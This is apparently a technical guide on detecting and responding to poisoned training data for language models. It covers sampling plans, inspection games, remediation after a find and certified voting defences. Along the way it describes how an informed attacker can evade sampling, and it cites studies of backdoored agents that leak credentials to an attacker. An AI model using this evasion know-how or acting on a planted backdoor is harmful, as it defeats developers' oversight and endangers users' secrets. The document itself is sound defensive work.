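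Even with these weights, a budget of 5,000 reviews has little chance of detecting an attack. With a d of 100 for preference data, about 4,950 reviews would still go to the web and only about 50 to fine-tuning, and each attack would have a 0.35% chance of detection. The web is so large that most of almost any budget divided this way would go to it.

### Choosing rates when the attacker knows them

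An attacker who learns the sampling rates can put the poison in the sources that inspectors sample least. Inspection games are mathematical models of this conflict between an inspector who can't check everything and someone who may want to cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control research in the 1960s and surveys its later use in auditing and environmental control.

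An inspector might have 2,550 reviews to divide between 100,000 fine-tuning examples and 50,000 preference pairs. The attacker needs 250 poisoned items in one set or the other, and reviewers recognise 70% of the poisoned items they see. If the inspector gives each set 1,275 reviews, the chance of detection is 89% in the fine-tuning data and 99% in the preference data, so an attacker who knows this will poison the fine-tuning data.

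The inspector should move reviews to fine-tuning until the attacker has no reason to prefer either set. With the same recognition rate in both, the chances of detection are practically equal when

n₁ × d₁ / N₁ = n₂ × d₂ / N₂

Here d is the same for both sets, so the set with twice as many items gets twice as many reviews. The fine-tuning data gets 1,700 and the preference data gets 850, for a 95% chance of detection in each. Any other split lowers the chance in one set, and a well-informed attacker would choose that set.

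The attacker may also value the targets differently. If a backdoor planted through fine-tuning is worth twice as much to the attacker as one planted through preference data, the inspector should make its chance of escaping detection half as large. This takes about 1,830 reviews for fine-tuning and 720 for preference data, which leave escape chances of 4.0% and 7.9%. Doubling the value of the fine-tuning backdoor shifts only 130 reviews, so the inspector doesn't need a precise estimate of how much the attacker values each target.

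IAEA (1982), a statistical manual for nuclear inspectors, applies the same idea to a uranium fuel factory with seven strata. The inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the removal of 1,500 kg of uranium. They check 470 of 12,000 items that hold 20 kg each, 475 of 47,760 items that hold 5 kg, and 3 of 2,770 items that hold about 0.4 kg. The sampling rate is roughly proportional to the amount of uranium in an item, as in monetary-unit sampling.

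The manual then tests three ways of taking the 1,500 kg from several strata at once. The chance of missing the theft is between 4.3% and 4.9% in all three cases, although the chance of missing it in any single stratum is often much higher. Solving the full game gives almost the same samples, with 479 and 477 items from the two largest strata. The rule also stays the same when some items take longer to check than others.

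An attacker who puts 125 poisoned items in the fine-tuning data and 125 in the preference data therefore still faces a 95% chance of detection. This assumes that the attack needs 250 items in total. An inspector who is worried about the two-stage attacks described earlier, which can work with fewer items, should choose a lower d.

Once the rates are equalised, the inspector can publish them, but nobody should be able to predict which items the inspector will draw. If the inspector reads every 50th example from a known starting point, an attacker can put poison between the sampled examples. A public rule that selects items by their hashes is no safer, because an attacker can keep making small edits to an item, such as adding a comma, until the rule no longer selects it. The inspector should draw the sample from the frozen data with a secure random number generator.

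People can evade checks they recognise, as ticket inspection illustrates. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) discusses a complaint by Munich's city treasurer that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. In theory, the two should have balanced. One explanation he offers is that habitual fare dodgers often spot the inspectors before they can check any tickets.

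### Whom an inspection can deter

Inspection can also prevent an attack by making it a bad bet. Suppose an attacker gains g if the poison goes unnoticed and loses c if someone finds it. With detection probability P, the expected gain is (1 − P)g − Pc. This is negative when

P > g / (g + c)

which is equivalent to the threshold that Avenhaus derives for countries tempted to break an arms control treaty.

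If someone offers a contractor $50,000 to poison a batch, and getting caught would cost the contractor $200,000 in lost work and damages, any detection probability above 20% makes the offer unattractive. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, exceeding 20% takes 128 reviews, compared with 1,702 for a 95% chance of detection.

An anonymous web author has much less to lose. If discovery costs only $500 in wasted effort, the threshold is 99%. No affordable sample from 100 million documents comes close to that, so reading web text at random does almost nothing to deter attackers.

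Deterrence works only if the contractor knows about the inspections and the developer can trace a poisoned example to whoever wrote it. It may also fail against someone working for a government or a cause, who could value the gain at far more than $50,000.

False accusations weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. Avenhaus shows that when false alarms are possible, some cheating can occur if the inspector and the inspected party choose their strategies at the same time. If the inspector credibly announces a suitable policy first, the other party's best response is to comply. A developer should therefore tell contractors the sampling rates and penalties in advance, and confirm that an item is poisoned before punishing anyone.

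### Repeated attempts and relaxed inspections

An attacker who can return under a new name can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 95% chance of being detected, 14 independent attempts give the attacker a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first detection ends the attacker's access for good, that chance falls to 5%. Verifying contractors' identities is therefore very valuable, even if it doesn't help reviewers recognise poison.

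A contractor who makes regular deliveries can also learn from the inspector's habits. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends a model by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods, while the other side keeps count. Suppose a developer can thoroughly check two of ten deliveries, a check always finds poison, and the penalty equals the attacker's gain. The inspector should check the first delivery with probability

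(C(9,0) + C(9,1)) / (C(10,0) + C(10,1) + C(10,2)) = 10/56 = 18%

If the inspector skips the first delivery, the probability of checking the second rises to 20%. If the inspector checks the first, that probability falls to 10%, because only one inspection is left for nine deliveries. The inspector doesn't need to know whether earlier unchecked deliveries contained poison, because the right probability depends only on how many deliveries and inspections remain.

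von Stengel also shows that publicly committing to this random schedule can keep the other side honest, but only while inspections remain. A contractor who has counted two checks can safely poison the next delivery. The developer should therefore keep some chance of inspection for every delivery, including the last. It can also return to old deliveries at any time before training, because the frozen copies are still available.

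Rules that relax inspection after a good record create a similar opportunity. *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual from the North American Plant Protection Organization, describes several such rules for checking imported plants. Under one based on MIL-STD-1916, inspectors who have accepted ten lots in a row can sample 20 items from a lot of 1,000 instead of 48. If 10 of the 1,000 items were poisoned, the chance of drawing at least one of them would fall from 39% to 18%.

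Skip-lot sampling goes further by letting some lots through without inspection. In one of NAPPO's examples, inspectors check every lot until ten in a row have passed, and then check each lot with a probability of 40%. After ten more lots pass inspection, the probability drops to 10%. A data contractor would need about 35 clean deliveries, on average, to reach that level. If an inspection has a 95% chance of catching poison, a poisoned delivery would then have only a 9.5% chance of being caught. That is well below the 20% needed to deter the contractor with the $50,000 offer.

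Such rules make more sense for insects, which don't wait for inspectors to relax.

A good record can still justify somewhat fewer inspections if it gives the contractor more to lose. If long-term work raises the cost of getting caught from $200,000 to $450,000, the threshold falls from 20% to 10%. The developer could then reduce inspections to that level but no further, and should restore them if the contractor changes owners or new staff take over the account.

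### When poison comes in clusters

Poisoned items are often clustered, for instance in one file or on one website. Clustering doesn't affect the chance of finding one if the inspector draws single items at random from the whole dataset. Every possible sample of n items is equally likely, so the inspector is as likely to find one of 250 poisoned examples in a single folder as one of 250 scattered ones.

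If the inspector draws whole files, clustering can greatly reduce the chance of detection. Suppose the 100,000 fine-tuning examples are in 1,000 files of 100, and the inspector reads 17 random files, or 1,700 examples. If the 250 poisoned examples are scattered at random, the chance of detection is about 95%. But an attacker could fit all 250 into three files, and the chance of drawing at least one of those files is only 5%.

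The international plant-health standard ISPM 31 covers this problem because many pests gather in patches. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), the text of the standard, gives an approximate formula for inspectors who open random boxes and check everything inside. In terms of poisoned data, the number of files to read is

m = (θ / p) × ln(1/β) / ln(1 + bθ)

b is the number of items in each file, and p is the poisoned share of the data multiplied by the recognition rate. θ measures clustering, with values near zero meaning that the poison is scattered. For 250 poisoned examples and a recognition rate of 70%, p is 0.00175. With a θ of 0.1, a 95% chance of detection takes 72 files, or 7,200 examples. With a θ of 0.5, it takes 218 files, more than a fifth of the dataset.

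NAPPO quotes θ values of 0.016 to 0.090 for a fungus in grapevines. It also reports simulations in which inspectors needed data from more than 30 to 40 shipments to estimate clustering reasonably well. Past batches of training data don't indicate θ when an attacker can choose how tightly to cluster the poisoned examples.

NAPPO explains, citing research newer than IPPC, that simple random sampling keeps its planned chance of detection whether pests are scattered or clustered. IPPC is therefore too broad in saying that clustering always makes an infestation harder to find. Plant inspectors often check whole boxes because opening hundreds of boxes to take one fruit from each is slow. A computer can fetch 1,700 examples from 1,700 places almost instantly, so data inspectors have little reason to sample whole files.

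Sometimes a reviewer needs to see several examples by one contributor to notice anything wrong. Even then, it is better to treat each contributor as a stratum and read some examples from everyone than to pick contributors at random and read all their examples. With 50 contributors and 2,000 examples from each, 1,700 reviews allow 34 per contributor, and the chance of catching 250 poisoned examples by one person is about 95%. Picking whole contributors would require reading everything by 48 of the 50 for a 95% chance of including the one who is dishonest.

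If a reviewer divides a sample this way and finds poison in one contributor's work, 34 clean examples from a second contributor don't clear the second contributor's work. NAPPO describes a similar case, a shipment with lots of 20,000 and 40,000 items, from which inspectors take 200 and 400. If they find a pest in the first lot, they have to treat both, because 400 items are too few to clear the second lot to the same standard.

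### A plan for 5,000 reviews

The plan for dividing the 5,000 reviews uses a d of 250 for every source and a recognition rate of 70%. Reviewers read 1,700 fine-tuning examples and 850 preference pairs, all drawn at random from the frozen data. A cheap filter scans all 100 million web documents, and reviewers read a random 2,450 of the roughly 100,000 it flags. At the earlier prices, the reviews cost $11,250 and take 375 hours, and the filter costs another $12,500.

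The table gives the chance that reviewers find at least one poisoned item. The last two rows use the filter from the earlier screening example, first when it responds to the attacker's design and then when it doesn't.

| Where the poison is | Reviews | 10 poisoned items | 100 poisoned items | 250 poisoned items | 2,500 poisoned items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | 1,700 | 11% | 70% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
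| Preference pairs | 850 | 11% | 70% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Web documents, filter responds | 2,450 | 13% | 75% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| Web documents, filter doesn't respond | 2,450 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 4% |

If the filter works, the attacker is about equally likely to be caught in any of the three sets. Moving about 175 reviews from the web documents to the other two sets would make the chance of detection 96% in all three. If there is a 50% chance that the filter doesn't respond, the chance of detection in the web documents falls by roughly half.

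A well-informed attacker whose design evades the filter would target the web data. Even so, it makes more sense to spend the reviews on the sets that the budget can cover and to look for other defences for the web, such as a second filter that works differently. Strictly, the inspector should move reviews to the web until the chances of detection are equal again. But with no useful filter, even all 5,000 reviews would give only a 0.9% chance of catching any of 250 tampered web documents, and the fine-tuning and preference data would be left unprotected.

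The plan is also weak against small doses in the fine-tuning data, where the suggested d was 10. It has an 11% chance of catching ten examples, so a contractor who knows that ten are enough, and who faces the $50,000 offer and the $200,000 loss, would still find the attack worthwhile. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 37,000 reviews.

The developer could aim for deterrence instead. A 20% chance of catching ten poisoned examples takes about 3,150 fine-tuning reviews. Moving the extra 1,450 reviews from web data to fine-tuning data would lower the chance of catching 250 poisoned web documents from 97% to 75%, even with a working filter. A developer who trusts its contractors less than its web crawl might accept that.

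Using a strong language model as an additional reviewer avoids this trade-off. Claude Opus 5.5 could analyse every fine-tuning example and preference pair at length for about $8,100, at the earlier price of 5.4 cents per item. If it detected 30% of poisoned items, and its misses were independent, it would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten poisoned items. If it couldn't recognise the attacker's design, the human sample would be the only protection.

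Under this plan, reviewers read no web documents that the filter passed as clean. Moving 450 of the web reviews to random unflagged documents would cover part of this gap. If 500,000 poisoned documents had all passed the filter, reviewers would have a 79% chance of catching at least one. The move would slightly lower the chance of catching 250 poisoned documents when the filter works, from 97% to 94%.

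## Act on what the inspection finds

Suppose reviewers are reading 1,700 of 100,000 fine-tuning examples, as in the plan above, and one example looks poisoned. A second person should check it, because the zero-acceptance rule applies only to confirmed poison. If the second person confirms it, the dataset fails. The developer then has to find the rest of the poison and decide what to do about any model already trained on the dataset.

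### The first steps

The developer should pause every training run that uses the dataset and delay the release of any model trained on it. The developer should also pause runs that use other datasets with material from the same source.

The poisoned example is the best clue to the others, so the developer should not delete it immediately. It should save the frozen dataset, its hashes, its provenance record and the access logs somewhere that nobody who handled the data can edit. If a contractor or employee is under suspicion, few people should know about the finding until those copies are safe.

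The developer can then search all 100,000 examples for the same odd phrase, the same kind of response or nearly the same wording. It should separately collect everything from the same contributor, account or website, since an attacker may have varied the wording. If a model has already misbehaved, the developer can also work backwards from that behaviour. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence analysis to trace bad behaviour to the poisoned training examples behind it, starting from as few as one affected test example.

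### Estimating how much poison there is

Reviewers should finish the planned sample even after the first find, because a sample that stops there tends to exaggerate the amount of poison. If they find x poisoned items in the full sample, the best estimate of the total is

x / (f × s)

With a sampling fraction of 1.7% and a recognition rate of 70%, finding one poisoned example suggests there are about 84 in total. That estimate is very rough, with a 95% lower limit of about 5 and an upper limit of about 400, so the developer can't tell from a single find whether the attack was large enough to work.

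The searches that follow can give a better estimate of the total through capture-recapture, which ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a search for the suspicious phrase finds 40 poisoned examples, a check of suspicious accounts finds 30, and 24 examples are in both. The phrase search found 24 of the 30 examples from those accounts, or 80%. If it also found 80% of the poison elsewhere, the total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. Together the two searches found 46 different examples, so about four remain to be found.

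This calculation assumes the searches are independent. If the attacker also used an unknown account to plant examples with a different phrase, both searches would miss them and the estimate would be too low.

### How much has to go

A developer doesn't have to remove every poisoned item to stop an attack that needs a certain number of them. If h items are harmless and the attacker inserted M, the share to remove is

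1 − h/M

The table uses two of the values suggested earlier for d, 100 for a simple backdoor in pretraining and 10 for fine-tuning.

| Items inserted | Removal needed if 100 are harmless | Removal needed if 10 are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.9% |

Reading alone rarely achieves these rates. Suppose one contractor wrote 2,000 of the fine-tuning examples and poisoned 250 of them. Reviewers who recognise 70% of poisoned examples would miss 75 even after reading all 2,000, and several published attacks needed fewer than that. It is safer to discard all of that contractor's examples, which make up 2% of the dataset, and commission replacements from someone else. Removing single items makes more sense when the poison has an unmistakable marker or when the source, such as Wikipedia, is too valuable to lose.

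An attacker who expects a clean-up can insert more poisoned documents. If the attacker inserts 12,500 and the developer removes 98% of them, 250 remain. However, an attack that large is much easier to detect. If reviewers recognize every poisoned document they read, reading about 24,000 documents chosen at random from 100 million gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one.

After the clean-up, the developer should freeze the new version and draw a fresh sample from it. The old sample is no use as evidence about the new version, because reviewers have already removed the poison they found in it.

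### Why an average is a weak promise

Factories have a standard response to a failed lot, called rectifying inspection. The buyer or seller checks every item in the lot and replaces the defective ones. Lots that pass go through as they are, apart from any defects found in the sample. The average outgoing quality (AOQ) is the average share of defective items that reach the user under this policy:

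AOQ = p × A × (N − n) / N

Here p is the share of items in an incoming lot that are defective, and A is the chance that the lot passes. Good lots contain few defects, and bad lots usually fail and get cleaned, so AOQ is highest at intermediate values of p. Its peak is the average outgoing quality limit, which a factory can promise its customers whatever the incoming quality.

Suppose perfect reviewers sample 1,190 of 100,000 training examples and, if they find any poison, read and clean the whole dataset. However many examples were poisoned at the start, an average of at most about 30 will remain, or 0.03% of the data.

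That worst case occurs when the attacker inserts about 84 examples. The inspection catches the attack 63% of the time, and no poisoned examples remain. The other 37% of the time, all 84 remain, which was enough for some of the fine-tuning attacks described earlier. If the attacker inserts 250 examples, the average number remaining is even lower, about 12, but in one attack in 20 all 250 remain.

A developer should rely on the detection probability for a stated d rather than on the AOQ. The AOQ is an average, which is useful to a manufacturer that uses bolts from hundreds of lots, but a developer may train on a dataset once, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. The AOQ calculation also assumes that a full check finds every defect, and human reviewers of training data may miss some.

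### Retrain, roll back or continue

If a model has already trained on poisoned data, the safest choice is usually to retrain it on a cleaned dataset, but this works only if the cleaning removed enough of the poison. A company that must make a model forget a customer's data for privacy reasons knows exactly what to leave out. With manipulated data, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that developers usually find only part of it, and the rest can do the same damage again. *Potion* (2024), which tested image classifiers with 0.2% to 2% of their data poisoned, also warns that undiscovered poison can bring the backdoor back after full retraining. For a language model, the cleaning has to bring the remaining poison below the dose the attack needs.

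Unlearning algorithms try to remove the effect of particular training items without retraining, but their results are too uneven to rely on. *MUBox* (2025) tested several on image classifiers and found that success varied greatly with the type of attack, even when the developer had identified all the poisoned data.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint can avoid much of the retraining. If someone poisoned only the fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the model as it was before fine-tuning. Rolling back is harder when the pretraining data was poisoned, because the poison may be spread throughout. With 250 poisoned documents at random positions, the first appears after about 0.4% of training on average, so no useful checkpoint predates all of them.

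A slightly poisoned checkpoint may still be acceptable. Souly and colleagues found that backdoors took effect after a similar number of poisoned documents in models of different sizes, and that 100 were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. If a dataset contained 250 poisoned documents, a model a fifth of the way through training would have trained on about 50 of them. But if the dataset contained 1,000, the model would already have trained on about 200, so accepting the checkpoint depends on a good estimate of the total.

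The option that uses the fewest resources is to keep the model and continue training it on clean data, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the agent backdoor rarely showed after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations, and clean training then made it visible. With the ordinary trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was already 92.0% after clean fine-tuning and barely changed in the later stages.

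Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied what happens when a developer unknowingly starts from a backdoored model. The backdoor made a coding agent send secret credentials to an attacker, and it worked in all 100 tests before the developer's training. The researchers then trained the models with clean fine-tuning, followed by clean reinforcement learning. They also tested a version that the attacker had strengthened before release.

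| Model size | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused most of the change, and reinforcement learning had almost no effect. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a difference of one or two points means little. An earlier paper, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), reports a similar contrast. Clean fine-tuning almost erased a simple backdoor from two small models, reducing the backdoor's success rate to 0% in one and under 5% in the other, but backdoors designed to last survived it.

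An early drop in the success rate is not a reliable sign that a backdoor will disappear. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data, one version of the German-switching backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the drop anyway.

When the trigger is unknown, the developer can also plant a harmless backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, hoping that the attacker's backdoor disappears too. Huang, Puri and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026). Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger set off the developer's planted action instead.

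Training the model to ignore the second backdoor worked much better, cutting the original backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. However, in the case they examined, the researchers still found signs of the original trigger in the model's internal layers. They also drew both backdoors from the same small set of triggers and actions, so a very different attack might be harder to remove.

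Clean training is therefore a sensible addition to retraining or rolling back, but a poor substitute for either. A developer who can only do clean training should treat the model as possibly backdoored and limit what it can do, for instance by denying it access to credentials.

### What an auditor may write after finding nothing

Most inspections will presumably find no poison. The auditor's statement should then let a reader work out which attacks the inspection could have caught. Here is a model statement for the fine-tuning data in the earlier plan, with invented test results and dates:

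> Between 1 and 4 December 2026, reviewers read 1,700 examples drawn at random from a frozen set of 100,000 fine-tuning examples and found no poisoned ones. The chance of finding at least one would have been about 95% if the dataset had contained 250 poisoned examples, 70% if it had contained 100, and 11% if it had contained 10. These figures assume that reviewers recognise 70% of the poisoned examples they read and that their misses are independent. In a test with 100 planted examples, each of a different design, they recognised 78. This statement does not cover designs that reviewers cannot recognise, deleted examples, or poison in the pretraining data, the preference data or the starting model. It also does not rule out small attacks, and published fine-tuning attacks have worked with as few as 20 poisoned examples. The statement is dated 5 December 2026 and applies only to data that matches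 the attached full root hash.

The 70% is the 95% lower limit from the test with planted examples.

The auditor should not write that the dataset is "free of poison" or "95% likely to be clean", since the inspection supports neither claim. If an earlier version failed the inspection, the auditor should report that and describe the clean-up. The auditor should also date the statement, because someone may later publish an attack that needs fewer poisoned examples.

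### Testing the trained model

Even a well-run inspection can miss poison that reviewers don't recognise, so the developer should also test the finished model. Ordinary capability tests are not enough, because poisoning may not lower a model's scores. Hu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models, and after pretraining the poisoned ones averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

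*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a test for poison that has no trigger phrase. In the attacks it covers, the task itself triggers the behaviour. For example, a model might mention a particular country whenever someone asks for a short poem. The auditor doesn't need the training data, but does need to query both the fine-tuned model and the model it started from.

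The method first looks for tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. The researchers prepared 4,229 prompts covering 141 tasks. The original model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same text, and the auditor compares the probabilities they assign to each next token. The measure of difference is

D = ½ KL(p‖a) + ½ KL(q‖a)

where p and q are the two models' probabilities and a is their average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. D is zero when the models agree exactly. The auditor averages D over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest scores.

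Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model, so in the second stage the auditor examines the model's responses. The auditor collects 90 responses from the original model and 90 from the fine-tuned model on each of the three tasks. A program then searches for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but are absent from the original model's responses and the prompts. If one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses, the method reports poisoning.

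The researchers tested this on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method reported the right task for 56 of them. It did better on the 53 attacks that worked, meaning the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses, and reported the right task for 45 of those. It also flagged one of 30 clean models.

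Part of this success comes from using 60% as both the definition of a successful attack and the threshold for detecting one. The method was weaker when the attacker planted a category, such as countries in Central America, instead of a fixed word or sentence. It also depends on having the poisoned task on its list. When the researchers removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

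The method also did worse when the fine-tuning data was more varied. With 40 or 100 clean tasks in the training data instead of 20, it found the right task for at most two of 12 poisoned models, down from eight. Keeping ten tasks for the second stage brought the number back to eight, but that stage then took 3.3 times as much work. Checking all 141 tasks would not solve the problem, because doing so flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

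Testing the model can't replace inspecting the data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box tests missed a loyalty planted in a model, while monitoring the training data flagged poisoned examples used to plant it.

### Training that tolerates some poison

A developer can also train in a way that limits what a few poisoned items can do, even if nobody ever finds them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a method for classifiers that works as follows:

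1. A program computes a hash of each training item and uses it to assign the item to one of k groups.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. When a new input arrives, every model votes on the answer, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Each item's group depends only on the item itself, so adding one item doesn't move any others. A poisoned item therefore affects one group, one model and at most one vote.

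This gives each answer a certificate, a number of changes to the training data that provably can't alter it:

r = ⌊(a − b) / 2⌋

Here a is the number of votes for the winning answer and b is the number for the runner-up, plus one if the runner-up would win a tie. The brackets mean rounding down. The formula divides the gap by two because a poisoned item can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two.

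For example, suppose 50 models classify a photo, with 35 voting for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 3 for other answers. The certificate is 11, because "cat" would still win by at least 24 votes to 23 if an attacker had added 11 poisoned images. Removing an image counts as one change, and altering one counts as two because it is a removal and an addition.

The certificate can never exceed k/2, so a stronger guarantee requires more models, each of which has less data to learn from and makes more mistakes. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on the CIFAR-10 photos. The median certificate is the number of changes to the training data that the ensemble can withstand while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

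| Dataset | Models (k) | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

The method works well for digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples. For photos, adding models eventually worsened both accuracy and the certificate. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) let the groups overlap in a controlled way. The overlap raised the share of test images with a given certificate by up to 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the dataset, without lowering accuracy.

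According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi suggest in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than about N/m poisoned items in a dataset of N, up to a constant factor. This is because when N/m items are poisoned, a random set of m will contain one of them on average, so a learner can't count on getting enough clean examples.

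For a task that takes 1,000 examples to learn, the limit in a dataset of 100,000 would be about 100 poisoned items. Partition-and-vote methods come close to this limit, because the developer can split the data into 100 groups of 1,000, each just large enough to learn from, and the certificates can then reach 50 poisoned items.

The researchers proved the conjecture for several simplified problems, including one in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, but not in general. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows what clean data looks like and can remove items as well as add them. It also implies that models that learn from fewer examples make stronger defences. When the researchers used better data augmentation, which creates varied copies of the training images, the certificates roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a set of traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

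The conjecture allows a larger dataset to tolerate more poison, which is compatible with the finding that about 250 documents are enough at any size. N/m is an upper limit on the poison that the best possible defence could tolerate. Ordinary training puts all the data into one model and has no such protection, so a small, fixed number of poisoned documents can still work.

### Why large language models don't use it

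*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends partition-and-vote to models that write text. A vote on each token is harder to certify than a vote on one label, because changing an early token can change everything after it, so the paper certifies two properties. Stability means that a given amount of poison can't change any token in a response. Validity means that it can't produce a particular harmful output, though harmless wording may change.

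In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of an AI agent using software tools into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a different tool. The models' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning.

Running all 500 models one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel removes the delay but takes far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times as fast, but lowered the median certificate to 163 and the accuracy to 54%.

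Voting can also help against attacks larger than the certificate covers. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker used an existing attack to poison 10% of a preference dataset. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against a vote of 20 models.

These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning or preference data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, and if that model had a backdoor, they could all vote for the attacker's answer.

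Protecting pretraining this way would be far more expensive. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 500 models. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens among them would give each about 12 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 600 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of the largest Olmo 3 model. All 500 models would have to run for every token, and together they would probably still be much less capable than one large model.

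For now, the method is more practical for narrow fine-tuned systems that make occasional high-stakes decisions. For example, a company could use one model for ordinary requests and require a vote only before the agent transfers money.
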